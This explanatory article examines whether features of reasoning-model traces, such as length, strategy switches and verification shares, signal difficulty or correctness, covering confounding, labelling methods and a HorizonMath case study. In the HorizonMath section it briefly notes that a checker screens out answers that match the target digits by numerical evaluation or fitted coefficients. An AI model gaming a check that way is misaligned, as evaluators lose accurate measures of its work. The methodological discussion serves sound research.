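# Whether chain-of-thought features signal difficulty and correctness in reasoning models

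## What reasoning traces are and what a feature could signal

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. On a hard problem, this chain of thought, or reasoning trace, can fill dozens of pages, and for many models anyone can read it. Researchers measure how long a trace is, how often the model changes its approach, how much of the text is devoted to checking earlier work, and how much to attempts the model later abandons. Any such measurement is a trace feature.

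Interest in these features is partly practical. If a feature reliably accompanied wrong answers, a user who did not know the right answer could take it as a warning, and a developer could try to train the model to avoid it. But "accompanied", "wrong" and "hard" can each mean several things.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the model repeats the calculation with the new token added. This loop produces both the trace and the answer, which most open models separate with a pair of markers.

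Reasoning models are distinguished by their training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 whose traces are open to read, was rewarded for reaching correct answers rather than for following human examples of reasoning, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A separate reward for format led the model to put its reasoning before its answer, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. Training methods vary, and *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) notes that Qwen3, another Chinese model family, was also penalised for inconsistencies. Rewarding the final answer favours whatever text tends to come before correct answers, but puts little direct pressure on that text to be short, tidy or logically sound.

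Because the sampling program draws at random, the same model can solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. One different word early on changes the probabilities of everything after it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, therefore describe a model's success on a question as a rate estimated from repeated runs. The outcome can still be undecided part-way through a trace. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, took 80 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 had answered a competition problem incorrectly. They cut each trace off after its first abandoned attempt and had the model continue from there eight times. About 21% of the continuations reached the right answer.

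Here is an invented trace, far shorter than a real one. The problem is to count the ways to cover a 2-by-10 board with 2-by-1 dominoes.

> I need a way to count the tilings without drawing them all, and then a small case to test it on. Let me sort them by how many dominoes lie flat. With none flat, there is 1 tiling. With two flat, they sit one above the other, and the pair can start in any of 9 columns, which gives 9 more tilings. With four flat, there are two pairs to place, and the number of cases is growing. Alternatively, look at the left edge. Either one upright domino covers it, which leaves a 2-by-9 board, or a flat pair does, which leaves a 2-by-8 board. So each count is the sum of the previous two, and the counts for widths 1 to 10 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and 89. Let me check the 2-by-3 board. It fits three upright dominoes, or one upright domino with a flat pair to its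 left or right. That makes 3, which matches the list. The answer is 89.

The first sentence is a plan. The model then tries one approach, drops it, switches strategy at "Alternatively" and ends with a check. By word count, the abandoned approach takes up about a third of the text and the check a little under a fifth. Real studies need a labelling procedure to measure such shares. The final answer of 89 is correct, and the abandoned approach would also have reached it, since 1 + 9 + 28 + 35 + 15 + 1 = 89. Counting switches doesn't show whether this one was good judgement or wasted effort.

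### Correct answers and valid steps

A run is correct if its final answer matches the reference answer. Its reasoning is valid if the steps contain no false claim and support the conclusion. A run can have one without the other, and in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had three frontier models write numbered solutions to 79 very hard physics questions, 237 solutions in all, and recorded separately whether the answer was right and the first step, if any, where the model committed to a false claim. They did not count trying an approach and discarding it as an error, so the domino trace above would pass.

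Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the working. About one in six right answers therefore came with an error. Most of these errors did little harm because the model repaired them, they were in a side remark, or the conclusion held despite them. The argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions. In one of them, part of the question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but it had reasoned about the amplitude, which also falls.

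On these questions, a right answer was a fair sign that the argument was sound, but the solutions were orderly write-ups produced on request, and raw traces are messier. Soundness is also much harder to measure than whether the answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues collected one set of annotations from physicists and another from language models. The two sets agreed on whether the answer was right in 95.6% of cases, on whether the working contained an error in 79.3%, and on the exact step in only 51.4% of the cases where both named one. Research on trace features therefore mostly scores the final answer. Even that score depends on a correct answer key, and of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

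### Three meanings of difficulty

A "hard" problem can mean one that is hard for people. Competition organisers sort problems into levels, experts rate them, and psychometricians estimate difficulty from the results of thousands of students. Feng and colleagues use labels based on human difficulty.

Difficulty can also mean how hard a question is for a given model, measured by the pass rate, the share of the model's runs that are correct. This estimate is coarse when runs are few. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran their small models 50 times per question but a larger one only 5 times, so its pass rate could take only six values. A variant uses results from many models. In the Rasch model, borrowed from educational testing, the probability that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty β is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)), and a fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain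 a table of right and wrong answers. Both measures reflect success on final answers, not the quality of the proof, as *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) points out about its own Rasch scores.

A third meaning of difficulty is the size of the problem, such as the number of digits to multiply or the length of the board. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) cites one definition that uses the minimum number of computational steps to a solution. An experimenter can increase the size without changing anything else, but the effort a given size requires depends on the method. A 2-by-20 board has 10,946 tilings, too many to list by hand, yet counting them with the rule in the domino trace takes just ten more additions.

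In practice the three disagree considerably. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted Rasch difficulties to the results of several thousand language models and compared them with older measures. The number of reasoning steps a problem takes correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. School grade and expert ratings did little better on most datasets. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) labelled questions about Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of steps they required, but accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for only three of twelve models. The gap between human and model difficulty may widen as models improve. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable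 reasoning effort, on problems whose difficulty for secondary-school students was known. The correlation between difficulty for the students and difficulty for the model, estimated from its internal activations, fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort.

To interpret a finding that a feature "tracks difficulty," one therefore needs to know for whom the questions are difficult. Pass rate is also tied to correctness, because it is the share of runs that are correct. If a model solves a question one time in ten, nine of its ten runs are incorrect. Any feature that merely rises on questions with low pass rates will then look like a sign of error.

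### What it means for a feature to signal something

The weakest claim is that a feature differs on average between two groups of runs. Supporting it takes two averages and a margin of error that accounts for the similarity between runs on the same question. For example, *U-Space* (2026) reports that on four benchmarks the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. It also found that the two length distributions overlap too much for length to determine whether an individual trace is correct.

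Predicting whether a single run is correct requires more than a difference between group averages. Suppose a feature is normally distributed among both correct and incorrect runs, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. With 5,000 runs in each group, that difference is ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the AUROC, the probability that the feature ranks a random correct run above a random incorrect one, is only 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. A predictive claim needs an AUROC or similar measure from questions not used to choose the feature or its threshold. It also needs a baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted success from a model's activations before it wrote any tokens, with an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings. A trace feature that does as well across a mixed set of questions may only reflect which questions are hard.

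The causal claim is that changing the feature would change the outcome. Observation alone cannot establish this; it takes an intervention. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy differs between traces with and without a given behaviour, and they warn that a behaviour may be a consequence of the model already being on the right track. To test the effect of length, Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, proposes randomly assigning runs of the same model on the same question to different token budgets and comparing how often they succeed.

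Feng and colleagues generated 64 runs per problem, ranked them by a trace feature and kept only the top one. Accuracy rose, and they present this as causal evidence. But the result only shows that the feature predicts correctness, because the ranking selected runs that were going to be correct anyway and didn't change any of them. In their other experiment they did intervene, by deleting the abandoned attempt from a trace before the model continued.

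The fourth and last claim is that a feature describes the model's computation, so that a passage of checking in the text corresponds to checking inside the model. This claim is about faithfulness and needs evidence from outside the text. The other three claims can hold without it. For example, a habitual phrase that happened to precede wrong answers would predict them even if it described nothing about the computation.

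### Why pooled averages mislead

Most reports of average differences pool runs from many questions, and pooling can reverse the answer. Take two questions and ten runs on each.

| | Correct runs | Wrong runs | Mean length of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 9 runs of 2,000 tokens | 1 run of 1,000 tokens | 1,900 |
| Hard question | 1 run of 12,000 tokens | 9 runs of 10,000 tokens | 10,200 |
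| Both together | average 3,000 | average 9,100 | 6,050 |

On both the easy and the hard question, the wrong runs are shorter than the correct ones. When the two questions are pooled, the wrong runs are three times as long, because every run on the hard question is long and that question supplies nine of the ten wrong answers. Pooling therefore makes long traces look like a sign of error. Difficulty is a confounder here because it increases both trace length and the chance of a wrong answer, and the reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) gives the textbook example, in which patients on a treatment recover better overall although the treatment harms patients in every age group.

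Pooling problems of different difficulty can hide a relation in real data. Wang reanalysed the times people took over visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, successful attempts took longer by 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 27%. Across puzzles the relation was reversed, at −0.54, because easy puzzles are both quick and usually solved. The two effects nearly cancelled in the pooled data, so time and success appeared almost unrelated. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found that a model's confidence and the faithfulness of its chain of thought correlated at −0.97 across language averages but at −0.01 within a language. Often the data do not allow such a check. *Mat-Pref* (2026), on a model for materials science, reports incorrect traces of 1,764 characters against 1,712 for correct ones and notes that easier questions could explain the difference.

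Discarding the wrong runs does not control for difficulty, because the correct runs that remain come disproportionately from easy questions. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compared a measure of faithfulness on correct runs with the same measure on all runs. Differences between tasks with different numbers of operations accounted for 21.9% to 42.8% of the gap.

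To correct for this, researchers compare each run only with other runs on the same question. They subtract the question's mean length from the length of each run, which removes the question's overall effect on length. On the easy question, whose mean is 1,900 tokens, the correct runs become +100 and the wrong run −900. On the hard question, whose mean is 10,200, the correct run becomes +1,800 and the wrong runs −200. Every correct run is now above zero, meaning it is longer than average for its question, and every wrong run is below zero.

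Correctness scores also need their question's mean subtracted. If a correct run scores 1 and a wrong run 0, the mean is 0.9 on the easy question and 0.1 on the hard one, so a correct run becomes +0.1 and +0.9 respectively. The two sets of remainders have a correlation of +0.95, compared with −0.73 for the raw figures. A regression line through the remainders has a slope of 1,500 tokens, the average of the two within-question gaps of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

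Feng and colleagues compared runs within each question, generating 16 runs per question for each of ten models. They excluded questions on which every run was correct or every run was wrong, since these allow no comparison between correct and wrong runs. Nyandwi and colleagues took 8 runs per question and averaged the within-question differences in accuracy. For expressions of doubt, pooled and within-question comparisons gave different results. Pooled over eight language models and three benchmarks, traces that expressed uncertainty were correct 13.9 percentage points less often than those that did not. Within questions, for the reasoning version of one small model on competition mathematics, the difference was +0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero. Question difficulty seems the most likely explanation for the change, but it may not account for all of it because the two figures cover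 different models and benchmarks.

Subtraction doesn't remove differences in scale between questions. In the example, the hard question's gap is twice as large in tokens, so it dominates the result, even though the easy question's gap is much larger in proportion (a factor of 2 against 1.2). Some researchers therefore take logarithms of the lengths, as Wang does, or divide by the spread of lengths within each question, as *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does. That study also found that the link between length and accuracy was concentrated in questions the model sometimes solves, which are the ones the method keeps. The comparison can't be made for a problem that no run has solved.

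Even when the question is held fixed, a correlation doesn't establish a cause, because runs on the same question can differ in ways that affect both the feature and the outcome. For most of their models, Feng and colleagues used a mix of four sampling temperatures across the 16 runs. Temperature controls how random the draws are and might alter both length and accuracy. An early mistake in a trace can also affect both, by making the run longer while the model searches for the error and by making it more likely to fail. In that case the extra length would be a result of the mistake, and shortening the trace would not correct it.

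## How a trace is turned into numbers

Researchers usually compute a trace feature by cutting the trace into segments, labeling each segment and counting the labels. This invented trace is short enough to try the main procedures on. The model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5.

> First, I'll list them: 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17, 19. Wait, does 1 belong? Yes, neither 2 nor 5 divides it. The list will be long, so I'll count the numbers that fail and subtract. There are 50 multiples of 2. Similarly, there are 20 multiples of 5. That leaves 100 − 70 = 30. Wait, that removes the multiples of 10 twice. Alternatively, look at last digits. A number passes if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which is 4 in every ten, so 40 in all. Let me verify with the list. It has 8 numbers up to 20, and 4 in every ten also gives 8. The answer is 40.

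The model changes approach twice. It starts a list, drops it to count the numbers that fail, and then drops the count to look at last digits.

Cutting a trace into segments also involves a choice. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), which covers 6,000 traces from the small open model Qwen3-8B, treats every non-empty line as a segment. Under that rule, the trace above is one segment, but cutting it at the end of each sentence produces 13.

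### Counting keywords

The simplest procedure is to have a program count how many times phrases from a list appear in a trace. This needs no labels, takes little compute and is exactly repeatable. For instance, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used rule-based cues to track backtracking, self-verification and strategy switching during a model's training.

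Feng and colleagues published a list of 54 phrases. On the trace above it produces six matches.

| Match | What follows | Change of approach? |
|---|---|---|
| "First," | The first approach begins | No |
| "Wait" | A check that changes nothing | No |
| "Similarly" | The next step of the same calculation | No |
| "Wait" | The model notices an error | No |
| "Alternatively" | Counting by last digits | Yes |
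| "Let me verify" | A check of the result | No |

The list produces six matches, but the trace contains only two strategy switches, and only one of them is among the matches. The list misses the other because it is expressed in ordinary words ("so I'll count the numbers that fail"). Some entries overlap, so a program that doesn't account for this would count "Hold on a minute" twice, once for itself and once for "Hold on". Others, such as "Looking at the answer choices", fit only multiple-choice questions and would raise the counts on those simply because of their format.

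Feng and colleagues used the list to cut traces into chunks, which a language model then labelled, rather than to count anything. An extra cut does little harm, since each piece gets its own label, but a missing cut can do more. The second chunk of the trace above, from "Wait, does 1 belong?" to "50 multiples of 2", contains a check, a switch and the start of a new calculation, but gets only one label.

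Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, built a keyword list to measure how often a small model backtracked when predicting the products of chemical reactions. They had trained the model on traces written by a larger one, Kimi K3. The list covers reversals ("wait", "oops"), revisions ("rather than", "going back") and branching ("alternatively", "could also be"). They fixed the list before running any experiment that might have tempted them to adjust it. They call it a surface measure, not yet validated against hand labels, and use it only to compare conditions.

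That caution is justified, because a chemist can write "rather than" to contrast two atoms, or "reverse" to describe a reaction, without retracting anything. The results also depend on the word "wait", which made up 87% of the matches in the reversal group. Without it, the rate for the untrained model fell from 11.9 to 6.2 matches per 1,000 tokens.

After training on Kimi K3's traces, the rate fell to 0.27, a drop far too large for miscounting to explain. Smaller changes are less certain. When the researchers told the trained model to consider alternatives, the rate rose to 0.66. They also extracted every molecular structure the model wrote down, and the share of traces in which the model replaced one structure with a different one went from 8.0% to 7.8%. That measure is also crude, since it includes intermediate products, but it suggests that the instruction increased the language of reconsidering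 more than actual reconsidering.

### Labelling segments with a language model

Feng and colleagues used a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which can take context into account. They gave it each chunk along with the five before and the five after, and it labelled the chunk "progress" or "review". A progress chunk produces information that later steps rely on. A review chunk reads, checks, restates, deletes or rewinds existing material without getting any further. The review ratio is the fraction of characters in review chunks. It is broader than the share of text spent on verification, because it also counts restatements of the problem.

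The most widely used finer scheme comes from research on how people solve problems. In 1985 Alan Schoenfeld, who had studied videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud, divided problem solving into episodes such as planning and verifying. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) first applied his scheme to a reasoning model. Trained human annotators labelled DeepSeek-R1's responses to questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) then automated the labelling with a system called ThinkARM. They used Schoenfeld's six original episodes, a seventh he added later (Monitor), and an eighth of their own (Answer).

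| Category | What the sentence does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Takes in or restates the problem | "The question asks about 1 to 100." |
| Analyze | Works out the structure of the problem | "Divisibility by 2 and 5 depends on the last digit." |
| Plan | Commits to a strategy | "I'll count the numbers that fail and subtract." |
| Implement | Carries the strategy out | "There are 50 multiples of 2." |
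| Explore | Tries out an idea without commitment | "Maybe the last digits help." |
| Verify | Checks whether something is right | "That agrees with the list." |
| Monitor | Comments on how the work is going | "This is getting messy." |
| Answer | Commits to a final answer | "The answer is 40." |

ThinkARM labels a trace sentence by sentence. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a guidebook of definitions and examples, along with the preceding sentences and the labels it had already given them, and required it to justify each new label. They labelled 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote in response to 100 olympiad-level problems.

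Labeling errors cluster between similar categories. The most frequent error was labeling a sentence Implement when the human annotators had labeled it Analyze. The two are easy to confuse because deriving a fact about a problem and calculating with it can look the same in writing. "Alternatively, look at last digits" is just as hard to label, since it could be Plan or Explore depending on how committed the wording sounds.

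Categories can also come from the traces themselves. *TRACES* (2026) asked a language model to suggest types for the steps in sample traces, without a fixed list, and then merged similar suggestions by hand. "Verification" and "substitution" came up often. The paper acknowledges that its scheme might not be the best one. Both schemes include verification, but they may not mark the same sentences as verification.

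Some studies give the labeller the whole trace at once. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each trace and return the numbers of the steps where the model backtracked, with a reason for each. Their prompt names "Wait", "But" and "However" as indicators, so the labels may share some of the faults of keyword counting. The rules for mathematics exclude minor arithmetic corrections, but those for graduate-level science count correcting a sign error as backtracking. Counts on the two benchmarks therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

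### Labelling with a small trained classifier

Using a large model to label every sentence soon becomes expensive. It is cheaper to have the large model label a sample, train a small model on those labels, and use the small model to label the rest.

In *Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) needed ThinkARM labels to predict how difficult exam questions are for people. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model built for classifying text, on 231,913 sentences that GPT-5 had labeled. The trained model takes a sentence and assigns it one of the eight categories.

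The classifier learned from separate sentences, so it doesn't use the surrounding context. "So 40 in all" might be a first calculation or the last line of a check, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a similar classifier that also receives the preceding sentence, which should help in such cases.

A small model trained to imitate GPT-5's labels learns its mistakes along with its correct labels. It may also do worse on text unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on traces about olympiad mathematics, then applied it to traces about medical exam questions and English reading comprehension, where the wording used to check an answer may be quite different.

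### Extracting a graph of steps

The procedures so far treat a trace as a sequence, whereas a graph also records which steps build on which. Feng and colleagues gave each complete trace to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for a diagram in Graphviz, a standard language for describing graphs. The diagram has one node per distinct step, light blue for successful steps and light pink for failed attempts. An arrow runs from one node to another if the second step uses information from the first. A new attempt branches off from the earlier step it returns to, not from the failed attempt before it. The failed-step fraction is the number of pink nodes divided by the total number of nodes.

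"Failed" here means abandoned, so a trace can have only blue nodes and still end in a wrong answer if the model made a mistake early and never backtracked.

The failed-step fraction depends on how finely the extractor divides the text and how it colours the nodes. The trace above can be drawn as six nodes: the problem, the list, the count of failing numbers, the last digits, the check and the answer. The model abandoned the list and the count, so the fraction is 2/6, or 0.33. If the extractor splits the count into three nodes, for the multiples of 2, the multiples of 5 and the subtraction, the fraction becomes 4/8, or 0.50. An extractor might also colour the list blue because the model used it again for the check, and the fraction in the six-node graph would then be 1/6, or 0.17. All three graphs follow the instructions. The length of a step doesn't affect the fraction, so a dead end of ten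 words counts as much as one of two thousand if each is a single node.

Every graph that Claude produced compiled without error, but compiling tests only the syntax. A graph that omits a branch or gives it the wrong colour will also compile.

### Agreement with human labels

Researchers test a labelling procedure by having people label some of the same text. Feng and colleagues labelled the chunks of 30 traces themselves and compared their labels with Maverick's, character by character.

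| | Maverick: review | Maverick: progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: review | 53.8% | 10.2% | 64.0% |
| Humans: progress | 1.2% | 34.8% | 36.0% |
| Total | 55.0% | 45.0% | 100% |

The two agree on 53.8% + 34.8% = 88.6% of the text, which Feng and colleagues round to 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If Maverick had handed out its labels at random in the same proportions, both would have chosen review for 0.64 × 0.55 of the text and progress for 0.36 × 0.45, or 51.4% altogether. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

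κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.886 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514), or about 0.77, where 0.886 is the observed agreement and 0.514 is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is lower with eight categories, so the same accuracy gives a higher kappa.

| Labeller | Task | Compared with | Accuracy | Kappa |
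|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Progress or review | Humans | 90% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | Eight ThinkARM categories | Humans | 86% | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa classifier | Eight ThinkARM categories | Humans | 80% | not given |
| Classifier with preceding sentence | Eight ThinkARM categories | GPT-5's labels | not given | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Any backtracking in the trace? | Humans | not given | 0.71 |
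| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Exact number of backtracking steps | Humans | not given | 0.23 |

The kappa of 0.75 measures agreement with another model, GPT-5. Agreement with people is probably lower, because GPT-5's labels differ from human ones.

Roytburg and colleagues' two figures come from the same 60 traces. The judge was fairly good at recognising whether a trace contained any backtracking but poor at matching the exact number of times. One reason is that this kind of kappa counts every mismatch equally, so finding nine instances where the annotators found ten is as bad as finding none. Another is that backtracking has no natural unit. Roytburg and colleagues point out that if a model suggests four approaches in a row, that might be four backtracks, one or none. The counts did put traces in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 with the annotators in mathematics. When the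 team added two other Gemini models as judges, the ranking of twelve reasoning models by backtracking hardly changed. Such counts can support a claim that one model backtracks more than another, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular trace contains exactly seven backtracks.

A labeller can also be accurate overall but biased in the category a study is about. Li and colleagues tested several labellers before choosing GPT-5, and GPT-4.1's accuracy was within a quarter of a percentage point of GPT-5's. On the same sentences, human annotators used the label Verify 1,148 times, GPT-5 1,249 times and GPT-4.1 only 855 times. GPT-5 therefore used the label 46% more often than GPT-4.1, a gap that makes it hard to compare verification shares from studies with different labellers.

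### How label errors distort a comparison

Label errors matter less if they occur at the same rates in correct and incorrect runs, because they then make a difference in review ratio look smaller but don't create one. The table for Maverick shows that it found 84% of the review text and mistook 3% of the progress text for review. If those rates held in every run, a true gap of 10 percentage points in the review ratio would appear as a gap of about 8.

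Labelling errors can create a false gap between correct and incorrect runs if the error rate depends on the outcome. Suppose that correct and incorrect runs both devote 20% of their text to checking. In correct runs the checks are tidy and begin with "Let me verify", and the labeller finds 90% of them. In incorrect runs the checks are mixed with recalculation, and the labeller finds 70%. The measured shares are then 18% and 14%. A larger sample would only make this false gap look more certain.

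Error rates vary with the kind of text. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of sentences from ordinary models and 86.0% of those from reasoning models. Gemini's kappa for the presence of backtracking was 0.80 on science questions and 0.62 on logic puzzles from a law school admissions test. To find out whether error rates also vary with correctness, researchers can compute agreement separately for correct and incorrect runs, since a single overall figure doesn't show this.

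A capable extractor may also detect a mistake and colour the branch pink, even though the model never abandoned that branch. The failed-step fraction would then predict wrong answers partly because the extractor had judged correctness. To reduce this risk, Feng and colleagues withheld the reference answers and asked only for the structure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the weakest at mathematics of the models in their selection experiment. Some risk remains, since even a weak solver can detect some errors in someone else's solution.

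### Counts, rates and shares

Once the labels exist, there are several ways to add them up, and they can point in opposite directions. Here are two invented runs.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| Tokens spent on checking | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Verification share | 30% | 10% |
| Strategy switches | 8 | 20 |
| Switching rate (per 1,000 tokens) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

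The longer run contains more checking and more switches in total, but its verification share is a third of the shorter run's and its switching rate is half. The number of verification tokens matters if more checking catches more errors, while the share is more relevant to how the model divides its effort. Incorrect runs are often longer than correct ones, so a study can report that they contain more checking or less depending on which measure it uses.

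Li and colleagues compared a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with L1, a version that other researchers had trained to keep to a length limit. Exploration rose from 13.2% of the original model's text to 15.1% of L1's, but fell from 1,309 to 369 tokens per response. Reading the problem rose from 4.2% to 9.3% of the text, while the tokens spent on it fell by almost half. L1 used fewer tokens in every category, but the shares of reading and exploration rose because both shrank by less than the whole response, which shrank by about 75%. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* found that its own training procedure shortened traces while leaving the shares largely unchanged.

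The category shares of a trace add up to 1, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. For example, if a run of 10,000 tokens includes 2,000 tokens of exploration, the exploration share is 20%. If the model then adds 2,500 tokens of checking, that share drops to 16%, although the amount of exploration hasn't changed. Across a set of runs, the covariances of any one share with all the others sum to minus its own variance, so some negative correlations between shares are unavoidable. A finding that correct runs "verify more and explore less" may therefore be one difference reported twice. One remedy is to report token counts alongside the shares, as Li and colleagues do. Another is to use the ratio of two categories, such as checking tokens to exploration tokens, which stays the same when a third category grows. Wang and colleagues' difficulty predictor uses both the token count and the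 share for each category, along with three measures of length and 64 counts of how often one category directly follows another.

Another common measure, the share of traces with at least one match, also depends on length. In the chemistry study, every trace from the untrained model contained a backtracking phrase, compared with 12.6% after training on Kimi K3's traces. But the untrained model's outputs averaged 3,934 tokens, while the trained model's traces averaged 488. If phrases occurred at random at the trained model's rate of 0.27 per 1,000 tokens, about 12% of 488-token traces and 65% of 3,934-token traces would contain at least one. Length could therefore explain much of the gap, although the models' rates also differ.

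The denominator varies between studies. Feng and colleagues count characters, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and they leave out the final answer. Li and colleagues count tokens and include the final answer for the open reasoning models. Aneesh and colleagues search for phrases only in the trace but divide by the number of tokens in the whole output, so a model that writes a longer answer after the same trace gets a lower backtracking rate.

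## Strategy switches and token shares on unsolved mathematics problems

In *HorizonMath*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to problems that mostly have no known answer. They report that models switch strategy more often as problems get harder, and that correct runs spend a larger share of their tokens on planning and verification, and a smaller share on exploration, than incorrect runs do. The evidence linking strategy switches to difficulty is considerably better than the evidence linking token shares to correctness, which rests on six correct runs.

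### The problems and the runs

HorizonMath is a benchmark of 113 problems from mathematics, physics and computer science, chosen because their answers are hard to find but easy for a program to check. Many ask for a closed form, meaning a finite formula for a number known only as a decimal. For example, the integral from zero to infinity of the fourth power of the Airy function, a standard function in physics, is about 0.0046380. Its closed form is ln 3/(24π²). The prompt gives the decimal to five significant figures, and the model has to return the formula as a short program. Other problems ask for a construction, such as an arrangement of points that beats the published record.

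The checking program compares a proposed formula with a high-precision value. A language model then screens out answers that match the digits but break the rules, for instance by evaluating the integral numerically or using coefficients fitted to the target.

The team assigned each problem to one of four levels. The counts below are from the first release (March 2026), which had 101 problems. The larger version also has ten problems at level 0.

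| Level | Description | Problems in the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Solution already known, used for calibration | 10 |
| 1 | Probably within reach of existing methods or of AI in the near future | 23 |
| 2 | Hard, may need new ideas | 60 |
| 3 | Possibly unsolvable | 8 |

These levels are people's forecasts, not pass rates. Results from the strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, give them some support. The model solved seven problems at level 0, three each at levels 1 and 2, and none at level 3.

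The trace analysis covers three Chinese models with open weights and readable traces: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Each model attempted each problem once, at maximum reasoning effort with a 128,000-token limit. DeepSeek solved three problems, GLM two and Kimi one, all at level 0. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13 correct runs would make a better sample, but OpenAI hides the traces.

Models with readable traces can be much weaker at research mathematics than the best closed models. First Proof (2026), a project that sets research problems for AI systems, tested five systems on ten problems in October 2026. The best system solved nine, while one built on Kimi K3, a successor to the Kimi model in the trace analysis, solved none. Traces from a model that nearly always fails may be a poor guide to how a stronger model writes on the same problem.

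### Switching rates by level

The team counted strategy switches with Feng and colleagues' list of phrases, which also matches phrases that introduce checks. The rates per 1,000 tokens were:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 3.41 |

The rate rises from each level to the next for every model, and the largest rise is from level 2 to level 3. Multiplying the rate per 1,000 tokens by the average run length in thousands of tokens gives a rough number of switches per run. For GLM, this is about 58 at level 0 (1.04 × 56.1) and about 178 at level 3 (3.00 × 59.4). GLM's average distance between switches, which is 1,000 divided by the rate, falls from about 960 tokens to about 330.

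| Model | Switches per run, level 0 | Switches per run, level 3 | Tokens between switches, level 0 | Tokens between switches, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73 | 99 | 860 | 550 |
| GLM 5.1 | 58 | 178 | 960 | 330 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86 | 219 | 690 | 290 |

These numbers are approximate. If the team averaged the rates across runs without weighting them by run length, the products will be off wherever long runs have unusually high or low rates.

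Wang, Motwani and colleagues also report that weaker models switch strategies more, with Kimi switching most at every level, followed by GLM and then DeepSeek. But in their figures, GLM switches least at level 0. That is also the only level where the three models' scores differ, and they differ by one problem each. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that frequent switching indicates a weaker model.

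The rise with level is harder to dismiss, because the correct runs at level 0 can't fully explain it. Even if GLM's two correct runs contained no switches, its eight failed runs would average 1.30, assuming 1.04 is a plain average over all ten runs. That is less than half the rate at level 3. The same extreme assumption gives 1.61 for Kimi and 1.66 for DeepSeek, against 3.41 and 1.81 at level 3. So even among failed runs the rate is higher at level 3 than at level 0, although for DeepSeek the difference could be small.

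Level 3 has so few problems, though, that one or two unusual ones could account for much of the jump. If six of eight GLM runs had the level-2 rate of 1.69, two runs at about 6.9 would bring the average to 3.00. The three models attempted the same problems, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

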